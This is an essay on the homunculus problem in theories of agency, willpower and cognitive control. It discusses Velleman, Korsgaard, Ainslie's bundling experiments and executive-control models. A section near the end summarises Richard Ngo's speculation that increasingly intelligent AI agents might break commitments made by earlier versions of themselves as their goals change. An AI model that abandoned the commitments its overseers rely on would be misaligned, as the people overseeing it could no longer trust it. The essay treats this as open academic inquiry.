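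The problem is that "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", in words that Jennifer Hornsby quotes in *Agency and Alienation*. Velleman asks what an agent contributes when she acts, and whether an ordinary mental state could contribute the same thing, since he can't solve the problem by adding a little person to the workings. An agent considers her motives and backs those that give her the better reasons. Velleman answers that a motive could do this too, if it were a desire to act in accordance with reasons.

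Suppose that on Sunday afternoon a student's need for rest bids 7 and her wish to work bids 6. She has an exam the next morning and slept for nine hours last night, so reasons favour work. Her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds 2 to work, which wins by 8 to 7. The following Sunday she has the flu and no exam. Even if the two bids are unchanged, reasons now favour rest, so the same desire adds its 2 to rest, which wins by 9 to 6.

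This motive differs from the eight ordinary drives because its one aim doesn't favour any of them. It can still lose to one of them. If her need for rest had bid 9 before the exam, it would have won by 9 to 8, and she would have stayed in bed against her own better judgement. Velleman accepts that the motive is one more competitor, but doesn't think this stops it from playing the agent's part.

He also has a better reply to Watson than Frankfurt had. The student can step back from her ambition and ask whether to act on it. But if she asks whether there is any good reason to keep her concern for reasons, her question already expresses that concern. She can't disown this motive while she is deliberating, so she doesn't need a higher one to approve it.

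The regress of motives therefore ends, but the student who wants to follow reasons still needs a way to work out which side has the better reasons. She can't just compare the bids, because rest had the higher bid. A simple scorer, which might add five points to work for an exam the next day and three to rest for a bad night, would be easy to build but would fail if a friend went into hospital or the fire alarm rang. To do as well as a sensible person, the scorer would have to identify whatever matters in any situation and assess how much it matters.

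Judging reasons is a large part of the ability we started with, but it needn't bring back the regress. A weather forecaster can weigh signs of rain against signs of sunshine without wanting either. The scorer could weigh the exam against the flu in the same way, without having conflicting wants for a second arbiter to settle. Velleman's account replaces an endless series of arbiters with one very capable part that it leaves unexplained. That is an improvement only if judging reasons is a different ability from settling conflicts between wants. Someone who thinks that understanding the pull of an exam requires feeling it will deny that the two abilities are different.

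The scorer may also need less understanding than the phrase "what reasons favour" suggests. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* argues against the view that practical reasoning has to involve thoughts about justification. If such thoughts aren't necessary, a part of the mind could respond correctly to the exam without any idea of what a good reason is.

Velleman's *Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996) examines the view that something can be a reason for a person only if it appeals to an inclination she already has. He proposed that action has a built-in aim, as belief aims at truth, so anyone who acts already has the inclination that reasons appeal to. In his later work, he specified this aim as understanding oneself. Ally's *Action, Reason and Will* describes the resulting theory as one in which agency is a special way of knowing and an intention embodies self-knowledge. Roughly, people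 want to know what they are doing, so they tend to do what makes sense to them.

That would be a much easier aim to pursue. The student has told her flatmate that she'll study, and she thinks of herself as conscientious, so studying fits her beliefs about herself better than going to bed does. A part of her mind could establish that by comparing each option with a stored description of her. But the same comparison would keep a lazy man in bed, because that is what he expects of himself. The aim is simpler because it no longer includes choosing well. Velleman can reply that a person who sees himself as lazy usually has other beliefs about himself that staying in bed doesn't fit, such as that he wants to pass his exams. Something then has to do the difficult task of working out which action makes the most sense overall.

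Hornsby thinks Velleman's mistake was to accept the causal story in the first place. She would look for the agent in the world the agent inhabits, not among the workings of the mind. She may be right about what an agent is, but something inside the student still has to send her to her desk when her need for rest is stronger. Velleman's motive might be what does so, whether or not it should be called the agent.

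### Unity as a practical requirement

Korsgaard would object that the student's mind is still a battlefield. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she describes a "combat model" of the soul, in which reason and passion fight and the person does whatever the winner wants. If nothing more were involved, she argues, it would be hard to say why a victory for reason should count as the person's own act any more than a victory for passion. She prefers a "constitution model", which she finds in Plato. In his city, a decision belongs to the city because it was made in the way the constitution prescribes. In a person, appetite proposes a drink and reason decides whether to accept. The action is the person's own because she reached it through this procedure, however strong her thirst was.

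Korsgaard thinks that people have to be unified for practical reasons. In a 1989 paper, she pointed out that even if the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do, they would have to agree in the end, because they share a body. Acting over time also requires unity. She describes a student called Jeremy who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He passes a bookshop and goes in to look for a book. Before he finds it, he meets a friend and goes with him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache. He goes home without having a drink, and his head now hurts too much to study.

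Jeremy is rather like the animal that walked back and forth between food and water. He acted on each of his impulses in turn and satisfied none of them. Korsgaard's remedy is to choose according to principles that cover more than the present moment, and to identify with those principles. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* quotes her as saying that people make themselves into agents by letting the principles of practical reason, and moral principles above all, guide their choices.

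A principle isn't a part of the mind, so it can't be a homunculus. But someone has to adopt it, and if Jeremy isn't yet a unified agent, it's unclear who could. Korsgaard answers that living things constantly make themselves. A giraffe keeps itself in existence as a giraffe by eating leaves, and it doesn't need an earlier giraffe to start the process. In the same way, a person can become one agent by acting as one.

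The comparison shows that the idea isn't contradictory. But biologists can explain how digestion turns leaves into giraffe, whereas Korsgaard doesn't explain how choosing on principle turns eight drives into one agent. She wasn't trying to. She argues that an agent has to be unified, and that requirement doesn't explain what unifies it.

The city may also be a misleading model. Annas notices a regress in Plato's use of it. Plato seems to suggest that a city is just because its citizens are, and that cities and people are just in the same sense. Each citizen would then be just because the citizen's parts are, and so on. Unity raises a similar difficulty. A constitution can unify a city partly because the citizens understand the law and can decide to obey it. If appetite has to do that, it needs some of the unity that the constitution was meant to explain. If appetite instead obeys because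 reason's signals suppress it, as hunger suppresses thirst in Minsky's cross-exclusion, then the suppression explains why Jeremy stays at his desk, and the constitution describes the result. Jeremy would also have to apply his principle, and he can't work out from "Finish what you start" alone whether a headache is a good enough excuse to stop.

### Steering by a map

Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, tries to keep something central in the mind without a central person. Like Dennett, who regards the self as a useful abstraction, she holds that the brain has no inner viewer and no boss. But she thinks he is wrong to compare the mind to a termite colony, in which each insect reacts to its surroundings and the mound gets built without a plan.

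Her alternative is a ship that steers by a map. The crew take readings from their instruments, and the ship's computer uses them to work out the ship's position and mark it on the map. The computer then compares possible routes to the destination and gives an order, such as to head due north at a certain speed. The crew carry out the order and take new readings, and the cycle repeats. The crew can be automatons who have no idea where the ship is. All the information comes together only on the map, which also guides the ship.

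Ismael thinks that people steer in a similar way, using a running account of themselves and their situation. On her reading of Dennett, the brain produces this account but doesn't use it to control behaviour, which would be odd for something that took so much to evolve. She admits that Dennett gives the account a much larger role in other passages, so they may disagree less than it first appears.

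A map lets the ship respond differently to the same signal in different places. A depth reading of ten metres might be normal at a harbour entrance but alarming in what should be open sea. A map also lets the ship resume a long voyage after sheltering from a storm for two days, because the destination is still marked. Ismael suggests that people keep a record of their own past for a related reason, since it allows them to make promises and carry out plans in stages. The woman learning a trade can go back to her workbench after lunch because she knows she is in the second year of four. This explains her return in more detail than Minsky's slow-changing ideals did.

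Ismael also explains how many parts can speak as one. When the judges of the US Supreme Court disagree, a vote turns their opinions into a ruling that belongs to the court. There doesn't have to be an extra judge who holds the court's opinion. She thinks that the "I" in a person's running account of themselves works like the court's "we". It would even be a mistake to identify the self with the machinery that produces the account, just as it would be to identify the people with the voting system.

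Simple parts can do most of this, so the map answers the regress about competence fairly well. But it doesn't supply an aim. The ship already has a destination before the computer compares routes, and nothing on a map favours Lisbon over Cádiz. If hunger favours one and the need for rest favours the other, the map shows the way to both. A vote could settle the matter, but the result would depend on what each drive favours and how the system counts the votes. Ismael compares the running account to a chief executive who sets long-term goals, but she doesn't explain where these goals come from. She says that the brain combines information from the senses for us, whereas a person's past selves, with their different commitments, become one "only by self-conscious discipline and work". The woman at the workbench needs that discipline when she knows where she is on the map but would still rather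 go home.

### The planner and the doers

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's "An Economic Theory of Self-Control" (1981) gives the arbiter an explicit aim. It models a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers. Each doer exists for a single period and cares only about enjoying it, while the planner cares about all the doers.

Suppose someone has twelve biscuits to last three days, and her enjoyment on any day is the square root of the number she eats. The first day's doer would eat all twelve, for an enjoyment of about 3.5, and leave none for the later days. A planner who wants the highest total would allow four a day, for an enjoyment of 2 each day and 6 in total. The planner can make overeating less pleasant, for example through guilt, or impose a rule that removes the choice, like locking the tin. Thaler and Shefrin used the model to explain why people put money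 into Christmas savings clubs, which paid little or no interest and didn't let them withdraw the money until December.

The planner's aim is simple enough to prevent any conflict inside it. But the model assumes that a person contains a planner who knows what every doer enjoys, can foresee all three days and can calculate the best plan. It doesn't explain how a brain could do this, so the planner is a stand-in, like Fodor's little man in the library. Such a stand-in is reasonable for economists who want to predict how people save. It also explains more than Minsky's remote-control Self, because Thaler and Shefrin say exactly what the planner is trying to achieve.

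The model also takes the planner's aim for granted. A planner who counted the first day's enjoyment double would allow eight biscuits on the first day and two on each of the others. It would be as single-minded as the first planner and as good at arithmetic, and the model doesn't explain why a person would contain one and not the other. Neither planner eats biscuits. Each benefits only when the doers do, so it has no reason to cheat them, whereas an arbiter that wanted something for itself might have one.

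## Who keeps the arbiter to its task

An arbiter that has aims of its own may break the deals it is there to enforce. Suppose the eight-drive creature's hunger and need for rest agree that hunger will control the body until four o'clock and rest will control it after that. At four there is still bread on the table, so hunger would gain by staying in the kitchen. The usual argument for an arbiter is that something has to make hunger stop. But if the arbiter also favours food, it will let the meal go on. Rest then needs a second arbiter to hold the first to the deal, and if the second has aims of its own, rest may need a third.

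This regress differs from the one about competence because every arbiter in it could understand the deal perfectly. Each arbiter also supervises the one before it and can stand beside it, rather than being inside it as in the earlier regress.

The series of arbiters continues only if every arbiter with aims would cheat unless something else stopped it. People keep some of the deals they make with themselves, so the series must end somewhere. It could end with an arbiter that has nothing to gain by cheating, with parts that restrain one another, or with a deal that each party keeps for its own reasons.

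### A stupid arbiter can still take sides

Replacing the arbiter with simple comparators doesn't guarantee that the task is done properly, because a comparator can be biased without being able to scheme. Suppose one comparator adds 2 to every bid from hunger. If hunger bids 5 and rest bids 6, it compares 7 with 6 and passes on hunger's bid. Rest loses whenever its bid is higher by less than 2, though the comparator needs no more intelligence than an adding machine.

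A simple comparator is easier to check. It can't invent excuses or behave better while an engineer is watching, and she can find its bias by examining the wiring. But making the comparator simpler doesn't reduce the bias.

Adding a second comparator to check the same two bids and reverse any wrong result isn't enough either. If the second comparator also adds 2 to hunger's bid, it will make the same errors and reverse none of them, but if it compares the bids correctly, the creature could have used it instead of the first.

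### An arbiter with nothing to gain

An arbiter is less likely to cheat if it does equally well however it rules. Dennett contrasted neurons with computer parts, which meet this condition because they get their power whatever they do. A scheduler, the program that decides which process runs next, gives processor time to the process with the highest priority. Processes may bid for priority, but Dennett describes the result as an orderly queue, not a struggle for life. He suspects this is why people feel a computer could never care about anything.

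If the creature's arbiter were like the scheduler, it would gain nothing from another hour in the kitchen. Hunger couldn't tempt it to ignore the deal, so it wouldn't need a supervisor to make it keep the deal. But the biased comparator has nothing to gain either, and it still favours hunger. An arbiter with no stake in the outcome isn't tempted to break its rule, but the rule may still be unfair.

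An animal may also have no such parts to build an arbiter from, if Dennett is right that neurons compete for nourishment and influence. Even so, a part can have needs without having a stake in the ruling. A judge needs her salary, but if it's the same whoever wins, she has no financial reason to prefer either side. A neuron would be in a similar position if it got as much nourishment for signalling "left" as for signalling "right". Anyone who relies on this answer has to show that the brain nourishes its neurons in that way.

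### Guards who guard one another

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed the same problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He took the question from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put guards over an unfaithful wife because nobody could trust the guards. Plato had been more hopeful. In *The Republic*, Glaucon agrees with Socrates that guardians mustn't get drunk, and adds that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

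If Juvenal is right, the guardians need guardians of their own, and so on without end. Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Having each guardian watch several others would reduce the number needed, but each might then have too much to watch.

Hurwicz's simplest way out is a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. The series can loop back because the guards stand side by side. Hurwicz adds the condition that watching a guard must make him honest. This is a lot to assume, since the three guards could agree to share the treasure.

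One of his examples shows how supervision can fail. Members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors. Another layer of supervisors would only have added another share to pay. The corruption ended when higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests. These officials didn't need anyone to guard them, because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

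Hurwicz also thinks there are rare people, whom he calls intervenors, who have both the power to discourage corruption and ethical standards that keep them from taking part in it. Plato's ruling part is an inner intervenor, and anyone who posits one has to explain how it came to have such good motives. Voters are a more useful model because they needn't be especially virtuous. They can remove a corrupt official from office, which gives the next one a selfish reason to behave. This power puts them above all the other guardians, even though the lowest guardians also guard them.

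The creature's drives could restrain an arbiter. Suppose it controls the body only while at least five of the eight drives support it, and a drive withdraws its support if the arbiter cheats it of its turn. Each drive needs to respond only to losing its own turn, not to unfairness in general. An arbiter that cheats four drives loses its position, but it can cheat three for as long as it likes, and if one of those is thirst, the creature dies. Mutual restraint therefore holds an arbiter to whatever enough of the other parts will support, which may not be its intended task.

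Hurwicz denies that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only his own strategy, enforces itself. People sometimes say that such an arrangement needs no guardians, but he objects that they usually consider only the moves that the rules allow, and a player may gain by cheating.

Hunger and rest might have a deal under which neither could do better by changing its bids. But hunger might still do better by taking control of the legs without bidding. To know whether a deal enforces itself, we have to consider everything the parties can do.

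### A deal between today and tomorrow

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that willpower rests on a deal between a single person's interests at different times, and that this deal needs no outside enforcer. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone like the writer John Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and undoes them by drinking in the afternoon. He needs a way to get through the hours when he prefers the drink.

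Ainslie explains such changes of mind by how delay reduces a reward's value. On his account, a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A/(1 + kD) now, where k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. Suppose k is 1 per day, and she can have 60 today or 100 tomorrow. The 60 is worth 60 to her now and the 100 is worth 100/2, or 50, so she takes the 60. Ten days earlier, the two rewards were worth 60/11 and 100/12, or about 5.45 and 8.33, so she planned to wait. Her preference changes half a day before the smaller reward is due.

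Now suppose that she faces this choice every five days, and that she treats the next five choices as one.

| Days until the smaller reward | Present value of 60 | Present value of 100 a day later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.00 | 50.00 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 14.29 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 8.33 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.88 |
| 20 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Total | 82.06 | 83.05 |

The five larger rewards are worth slightly more than the five smaller ones, so she waits. With only four choices, the smaller rewards are still worth more, at 79.20 versus 78.50.

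This works because the curve is steep at first and then flattens. A day's delay halves the value of a reward she could have now, but makes little difference to one three weeks away. If every day of delay reduced value by the same proportion, which economists call exponential discounting, combining the choices would change nothing. If a reward lost half its value each day, for example, 60 today would beat 100 tomorrow by 60 to 50, and every later pair would favour the smaller reward in the same ratio.

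She still needs a reason to treat five choices as one. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, describe someone choosing between another hour in bed and a jog in the wind and rain. If her choice affects only the next hour, she should stay in bed. But she may see today's choice as the best evidence of what she will do tomorrow and next week. Staying in bed would then make her lose the belief that she is going to get fit.

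No arbiter has to punish her for staying in bed, because as soon as she gives in, she loses confidence that she'll collect the later rewards. Each choice sets a precedent for the next. Ainslie thinks this process performs the function that people attribute to a separate faculty of will.

### Just this once

The table leaves out the option she would like best, which is to take the 60 today and wait on the other four occasions. That would be worth 93.05, more than either total in the table, so she will keep the deal only if she believes that an exception today would spoil her later choices.

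An exception gains her 10 today. The four later choices are worth 10.99 more to her now if she always waits than if she always gives in. Assuming she does one or the other after today, an exception is a mistake only if it lowers the chance that she'll wait by more than about 91 percentage points. People rarely learn that much about themselves from one lapse. A longer series makes the deal easier to keep, and with ten choices the threshold falls to about 61 points.

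The end of the series causes trouble too. If there are exactly five choices, only four remain when she reaches the second, and four aren't enough to stop her from taking the 60. If she can foresee this on the first day, she has no reason to treat the five as one, and the deal never begins. The deal needs a series with no end in sight. Staying healthy is such a series, since nobody knows which day will be the last, but a diet before a wedding ends on a known date.

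She also has to decide what counts as a precedent. Someone can skip a jog on her birthday and still believe that she jogs in all weathers, but "I was a bit tired" would be a more dangerous exception. Ainslie and colleagues mention excuses such as "New Year's Eve doesn't count", and argue that people would not need such excuses unless they treated one choice as evidence about others. They also report the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a smoker who promises to pay a fine if her friends catch her smoking, and then arranges trips out of town by herself.

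So Ainslie's deal needs no enforcer, but something must still tell a fair exception from a loophole. Ryle's soldier had the same difficulty in applying Clausewitz's principles. The regress of enforcement can end here, but part of the question about competence remains open.

### Experiments on bundled choices

Ainslie calls treating several choices as one "bundling". Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested it on eight rats. One lever produced sugar solution at once, in amounts varying from 25 to 150 microlitres, and the other produced 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions a press delivered the chosen reward once, and in others three times, at six-second intervals. Over 72 sessions the rats chose the larger, later reward more often when it came in threes. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres,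 where the rats didn't overwhelmingly prefer either lever.

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, found a similar effect in people. They asked 252 adults to choose between an imaginary $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until the two seemed about equally good. In other rounds they divided the same sums into three or nine instalments. Earlier studies had offered more money in total when they bundled choices, which might explain their results, because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden kept the totals fixed to avoid this. People would typically wait 266 days for the single larger payment. With three instalments, they would accept each larger one 443 days later than the smaller one, and with nine, 715 days later.

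On average, these results were close to what Ainslie's formula predicts when we add up the values, but people varied too much for Stein and Madden to show that the two were equivalent. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* found that bundling also affected cigarette smokers, with a stronger effect on delayed losses than on delayed gains.

This is good evidence for the arithmetic in the table, but it doesn't show that a deal can enforce itself, because the experimenters enforced the choices in both experiments. A rat that pressed the lever for the larger reward got it three times and couldn't switch after the first. The people who chose nine instalments couldn't switch halfway through either.

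Ainslie and colleagues came closer to testing the deal itself. They gave 230 students real choices between money that day, in amounts from $10 to $300, and more money 28 days later. There were eight treatments, and each student made 70 choices or sets of choices, one of which could lead to a payment. Some students made single choices. Others saw two or three choices together, for dates five weeks apart. In the "forced" version they had to choose the same way each time, but in the "free" version they could take the smaller sum on one date and wait for the larger sum on another.

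The researchers then estimated how many of the choices fitted exponential discounting, under which a person's preferences don't reverse as a reward gets closer. The share was 29.5% for single choices and 73.7% for bundled ones, and higher with three choices in a bundle than with two. In the free version with two choices, students answered both in almost the same way, although they didn't have to.

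This supports Ainslie's idea that people treat related choices as a set, but the students made all their choices in one sitting. The hardest test of the deal would have been to bring them back five weeks later, with money available that day, and see whether they kept to the pattern. Seeing the choices next to each other might also have encouraged them to give matching answers. And a higher exponential share means that people were more consistent, not that they were more willing to wait. The estimated discount rates were, if anything, higher in the bundled treatments, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

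Other researchers have tested the effect of precedent more directly by telling people that their present choice would probably predict their later ones. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, reports positive results in three of four bundling experiments. According to the review, people in two of them, by Kirby and Guastello and by Hofmeyr and colleagues, discounted the future less steeply after this suggestion, and even less steeply when they had to make one choice for the whole series.

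Ainslie and colleagues reject both studies as proof of bundling, even though Ainslie worked on the second. Kirby and Guastello told people that they would get to choose again later, but never contacted them. They also told people that the present choice was the best sign of future ones, which gave away the hypothesis, so people may have tried to give the answers the experimenters wanted. Hofmeyr and colleagues adjusted their offers according to each person's earlier answers, which can give people a reason to misreport their preferences.

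The strongest evidence against a self-enforcing deal comes from consumer research. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found that thinking about a series of choices made students less restrained. They offered 80 students a free rental of either a worthy film or a merely fun one. Of the half who expected a single choice, 57.5% took a fun film for that weekend. Of the half who also expected a similar choice a week later, 80% did.

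Khan and Dhar's explanation is that people optimistically expect to choose the worthy film next time, so they feel less guilty about choosing the fun one now. In a separate experiment, people predicted that they would make more virtuous choices later than they actually did. These students thought they were choosing the option worth 93.05. A future choice helps someone resist temptation only if she believes that today's choice will affect it. If she thinks she can always start tomorrow, it gives her an excuse to give in today.

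Ainslie recognises that his theory goes beyond common sense. In his chapter *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, he grants that people experience themselves as basically unitary, and that bundling has received surprisingly little recognition if it is central to how people form intentions. People can use a mechanism without noticing it, so this is a weak objection. But it means that the case for the theory has to come mainly from experiments, which support the arithmetic of bundling better than the role of precedent.

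### Bargains between goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that an agent's goals might hold one another to a deal in a similar way. Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency*, about how the goals of increasingly intelligent AI systems might change, treats each goal as a part that pursues its own interests and understands its situation well enough to protect itself. The agent also has a higher goal of systematizing the others, which roughly means fitting them into a simpler and more coherent whole. This higher goal bargains with the others, and their bargains determine how the agent's goals develop.

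The higher goal is therefore one of the parties, even though it looks like an arbiter. If its bargaining position were strong enough, it could override the other goals, and the agent would pursue only that single, simple goal. Ngo treats this as an extreme case. He expects that goals that gained some influence early could usually keep it as other parts became much more intelligent, much as his own childhood goals still affect what he does.

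But as Ngo points out, nothing outside the agent enforces these bargains. A later version of the agent may be under great pressure to break an earlier version's commitment, especially if the earlier version was badly mistaken and keeping the commitment would mean giving up a lot. The earlier version usually would not have been intelligent enough to predict whether its successor would keep the commitment.

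He thinks symmetry might help, because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. All of its successive selves would gain from a habit of keeping earlier commitments, so they might adopt one without enforcement.

This is close to Ainslie's idea of a precedent, but it has to work in harder conditions. The jogger faces nearly the same choice every morning, so what she does today is evidence of what she will do tomorrow. The successors in Ngo's account differ from one another in intelligence and beliefs. One of them could break a commitment because its predecessor was confused, and expect its own commitments to survive because it isn't confused. That is another version of "just this once", and a more intelligent agent may be better at finding such reasons.

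It may also be unclear what keeping a commitment would involve. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose most important goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who later concludes that neither exists. He could drop the goal, or replace it with something like avoiding torture while he is alive. If an earlier self had made a deal to protect the original goal, it's hard to say whether the replacement would honour the deal or break it. The parties would have to agree on an interpretation, with no judge to give one. Ngo calls these ideas speculative and vague, and considers it an open question whether agents would converge on keeping their commitments.

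## Whether brains contain a controller

None of the arguments so far depends on what is inside the brain. Psychologists and neuroscientists study whether it contains a controller as part of their research on executive control, or cognitive control, the processes that keep thought and action in line with a goal despite competing habits and distractions. They met the homunculus objection early because one of their best-known theories included something that looked very much like a little man.

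### The central executive

In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked what short-term memory is for. They had people hold irrelevant material in mind while reasoning, reading prose or learning lists of words. This impaired all three activities only moderately, though filling short-term memory should have ruined them if it were the mind's whole workspace. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the short-term store works alongside a "central executive", which has a limited capacity and handles whatever needs attention.

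They said very little about how the executive worked. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) accept that critics could therefore call it little more than a label for the homunculus. They reply that the label drew attention to a real problem and gave researchers something to investigate. They also hope to keep reducing "what is left for a homunculus to do", which is close to Attneave's condition that each homunculus do only part of the work.

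Baddeley reduced the role of the central executive by adopting a model by Donald Norman and Tim Shallice. In this model, familiar actions compete automatically, and a supervisory system intervenes only when that process fails, as it might in a new situation. Making tea in your own kitchen would then not require the executive, though it might if you were in a stranger's kitchen.

Experiments also led Hitch and colleagues to drop their assumption that the executive joins separate features into objects, such as "red" and "square" into a red square. If the executive did this, a distracting task should have harmed people's memory for coloured shapes more than their memory for colours or shapes alone. It didn't, so they concluded that the joining is largely automatic.

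But the executive still has many jobs, including planning, setting goals, switching between tasks and monitoring progress. Hitch and colleagues think it would be premature to drop the executive, because nobody has shown how a set of processors without a centre would do all of this. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to drop the term without replacing it. Still, the jobs reassigned to simpler parts between 1974 and 2024 were mostly the easier ones, and those left to the executive require most of the intelligence.

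### A number for conflict

A supervisor that steps in only when needed has to detect when it is needed. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (2001), Botvinick, Braver and colleagues complained that existing theories left control as a homunculus that "just knows" when to intercede. They proposed that the brain could instead detect the need for control by measuring how strongly incompatible responses are active at the same time.

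Their main example is the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink's colour. If the word "red" is in green ink, people are slow to say "green", because they automatically read the word, which activates "red" too. In the computer model that Botvinick and colleagues used, one set of units represents the ink colour and another represents the word. Both feed into response units, which inhibit each other. Another unit represents the task of naming colours and strengthens the pathway from the ink-colour units.

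Botvinick and colleagues added one unit that measures conflict. For two responses, it multiplies their activations by each other and by the strength of the inhibition between them, which is a simple case of Hopfield energy. If the inhibition strength is 1 and both responses are active at 0.5, the conflict is 0.25. If one is at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the conflict is only 0.09, although the total activation is the same. If either response is inactive, the conflict is zero. With three responses at 0.5, the unit adds the conflict from each of the three pairs, for a total of 0.75.

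The model then feeds this number back to the task unit, and no part of this loop has to understand what a colour is. High conflict on one trial strengthens the task unit for the trials that follow, so the word has less influence. When conflict is low, the task unit weakens again.

This explains some odd details of people's behavior. In the flanker task, people identify the middle letter in a row such as SSHSS. After a row with conflicting letters, they are faster on the next row if it also has conflicting letters, but slower if all its letters match. The model shows the same pattern because conflict increases its attention to the middle position, which helps only when the other letters are misleading. A similar model becomes slower and more accurate after a mistake, as people do.

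Botvinick and colleagues suggested that the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects conflict in the brain. It is more active when a color word is printed in ink of a different color, especially when such trials are rare and people are therefore less prepared for them. We would expect this pattern from a region that detects conflict, whereas a region that controlled attention should be most active when people concentrate hardest. But Botvinick and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence that this region then changes the level of control.

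The original loop was also too crude to reproduce one finding about the Stroop task, as Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) showed in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*. When "red" usually appears in the wrong ink, "blue" usually appears in the right ink, and the two words come in random order, people suffer less interference from "red" than from "blue". They can't prepare in advance, because they don't know which word is coming. A single control setting for the whole task can't produce this difference, so Blais and colleagues built a variant that can adjust control for particular items.

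Even a perfect measure of conflict would do only part of an arbiter's job, because it wouldn't determine which side should win. If the eight-drive creature's hunger is active at 0.7 and its need for rest at 0.6, the conflict is 0.42, and it would be the same if the two values were swapped. In the Stroop model, the colour pathway gets the extra help because the experimenter has told people to name the ink. Botvinick and colleagues say that conflict sets the strength of control in their simulations, while the instructions determine where it is directed. Their model removes the need for a homunculus to decide when to try harder, but it doesn't explain what chooses the goal.

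### Learning when to store something

Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Banishing the Homunculus* (2006), went further with a model that learns for itself what to keep in memory. They tested it on a task in which letters and digits appear one at a time. The target is an A followed by an X if the last digit was a 1, and a B followed by a Y if it was a 2. The correct response is to press the right-hand key for a target and the left-hand key for everything else, including irrelevant symbols such as C.

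Suppose the sequence is 1, C, A, X. To respond correctly to the X, the model has to store the 1, ignore the C, and then store the A without losing the 1. Something must let items into memory at the right moments and keep them out at others, which seems to require an executive.

In the model, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do this job. Their output neurons fire constantly, which inhibits the thalamus, a relay station that could otherwise excite the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. When "Go" neurons in the basal ganglia fire, they silence some of these output neurons. The thalamus can then excite one small patch of prefrontal cortex, which stores the current symbol. "NoGo" neurons keep the inhibition in place. Because different patches have separate gates, the model can replace the A without changing the 1.

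The gates learn through dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal reward. At first the model stores symbols more or less at random. When a response earns a reward, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go connections involved, and a dip after a mistake strengthens the NoGo connections. Learning to store the 1 is difficult because the reward arrives several symbols later. But dopamine neurons that fire at a reward gradually come to fire at whatever reliably predicts it. Once the model has held on to a 1 often enough and been rewarded later, the burst comes when the 1 appears, in time to reinforce storing it. The model learns the whole task this way, by trial and error.

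Frank and two colleagues tested part of this in people with Parkinson's disease, which reduces dopamine. Patients off their medication learned more from choices that turned out badly, while those on medication learned more from choices that turned out well. That fits the roles of NoGo and Go, although the experiment was about making choices, not storing things in memory. In a more direct test, a drug that increases dopamine release made healthy volunteers better at storing relevant letters but worse at ignoring the same letters when they later became distractions.

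The evidence from brain imaging is less clear. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* (2025) found that closing the gate mainly involved the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. This agrees with the model, which doesn't need the basal ganglia to keep a gate shut. A finer analysis of separate regions found activity in some parts of the basal ganglia, but the pattern didn't suggest that the whole loop was involved.

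Later models perform more of the executive's functions. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025) describes a model that learns to store several items in the same group of prefrontal neurons. This lets it remember more items, but less precisely, and it learns from reward when the extra capacity is worth the lost precision.

These gates meet the conditions for discharging a homunculus, since each does something simple and nothing inside it has to understand the task. However, the experimenters choose the symbols, the possible responses and what earns a reward. If they had rewarded B followed by Y after a 1, the same model would have learned that just as well.

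Hazy and colleagues saw a serious gap between their model and people, who don't need all this training. A person can learn a new task from a few sentences of instruction and a little practice, whereas a monkey may take months, and the model was closer to the monkey in this respect. They suggested that people spend childhood building up a stock of simple operations, which they can then combine quickly, but the researchers had yet to show that a model could do this. In a larger model they were building, a separate layer of units specified which task the network should perform. Something has to turn the words "press the right-hand key for an X" into a setting of the gates, and this is a large part of what the executive was supposed to do.

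### An army of homunculi

By about 2000, most psychologists agreed that a single executive explained too little, and they began dividing it into parts. Monsell and Driver, who also worried about "merely fractionated" homunculi, supplied the slogan "Let a hundred idiots flourish!" Researchers then identified separate functions for switching between tasks, updating memory and inhibiting responses.

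Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, argue that dividing the executive into parts mostly replaced one homunculus with many. Saying that a part called "response inhibition" inhibits responses explains no more than saying that an executive does. They think researchers have confused tasks with mechanisms. In the stop-signal task, for example, people press a key as quickly as they can but must hold back if they hear a tone. Many researchers, including Verbruggen in earlier work, treated the time people need to stop as the speed of an inhibition process. But that time also includes hearing the tone and selecting the response of stopping, so a person who seems to have poor inhibition may instead be slow to notice the tone.

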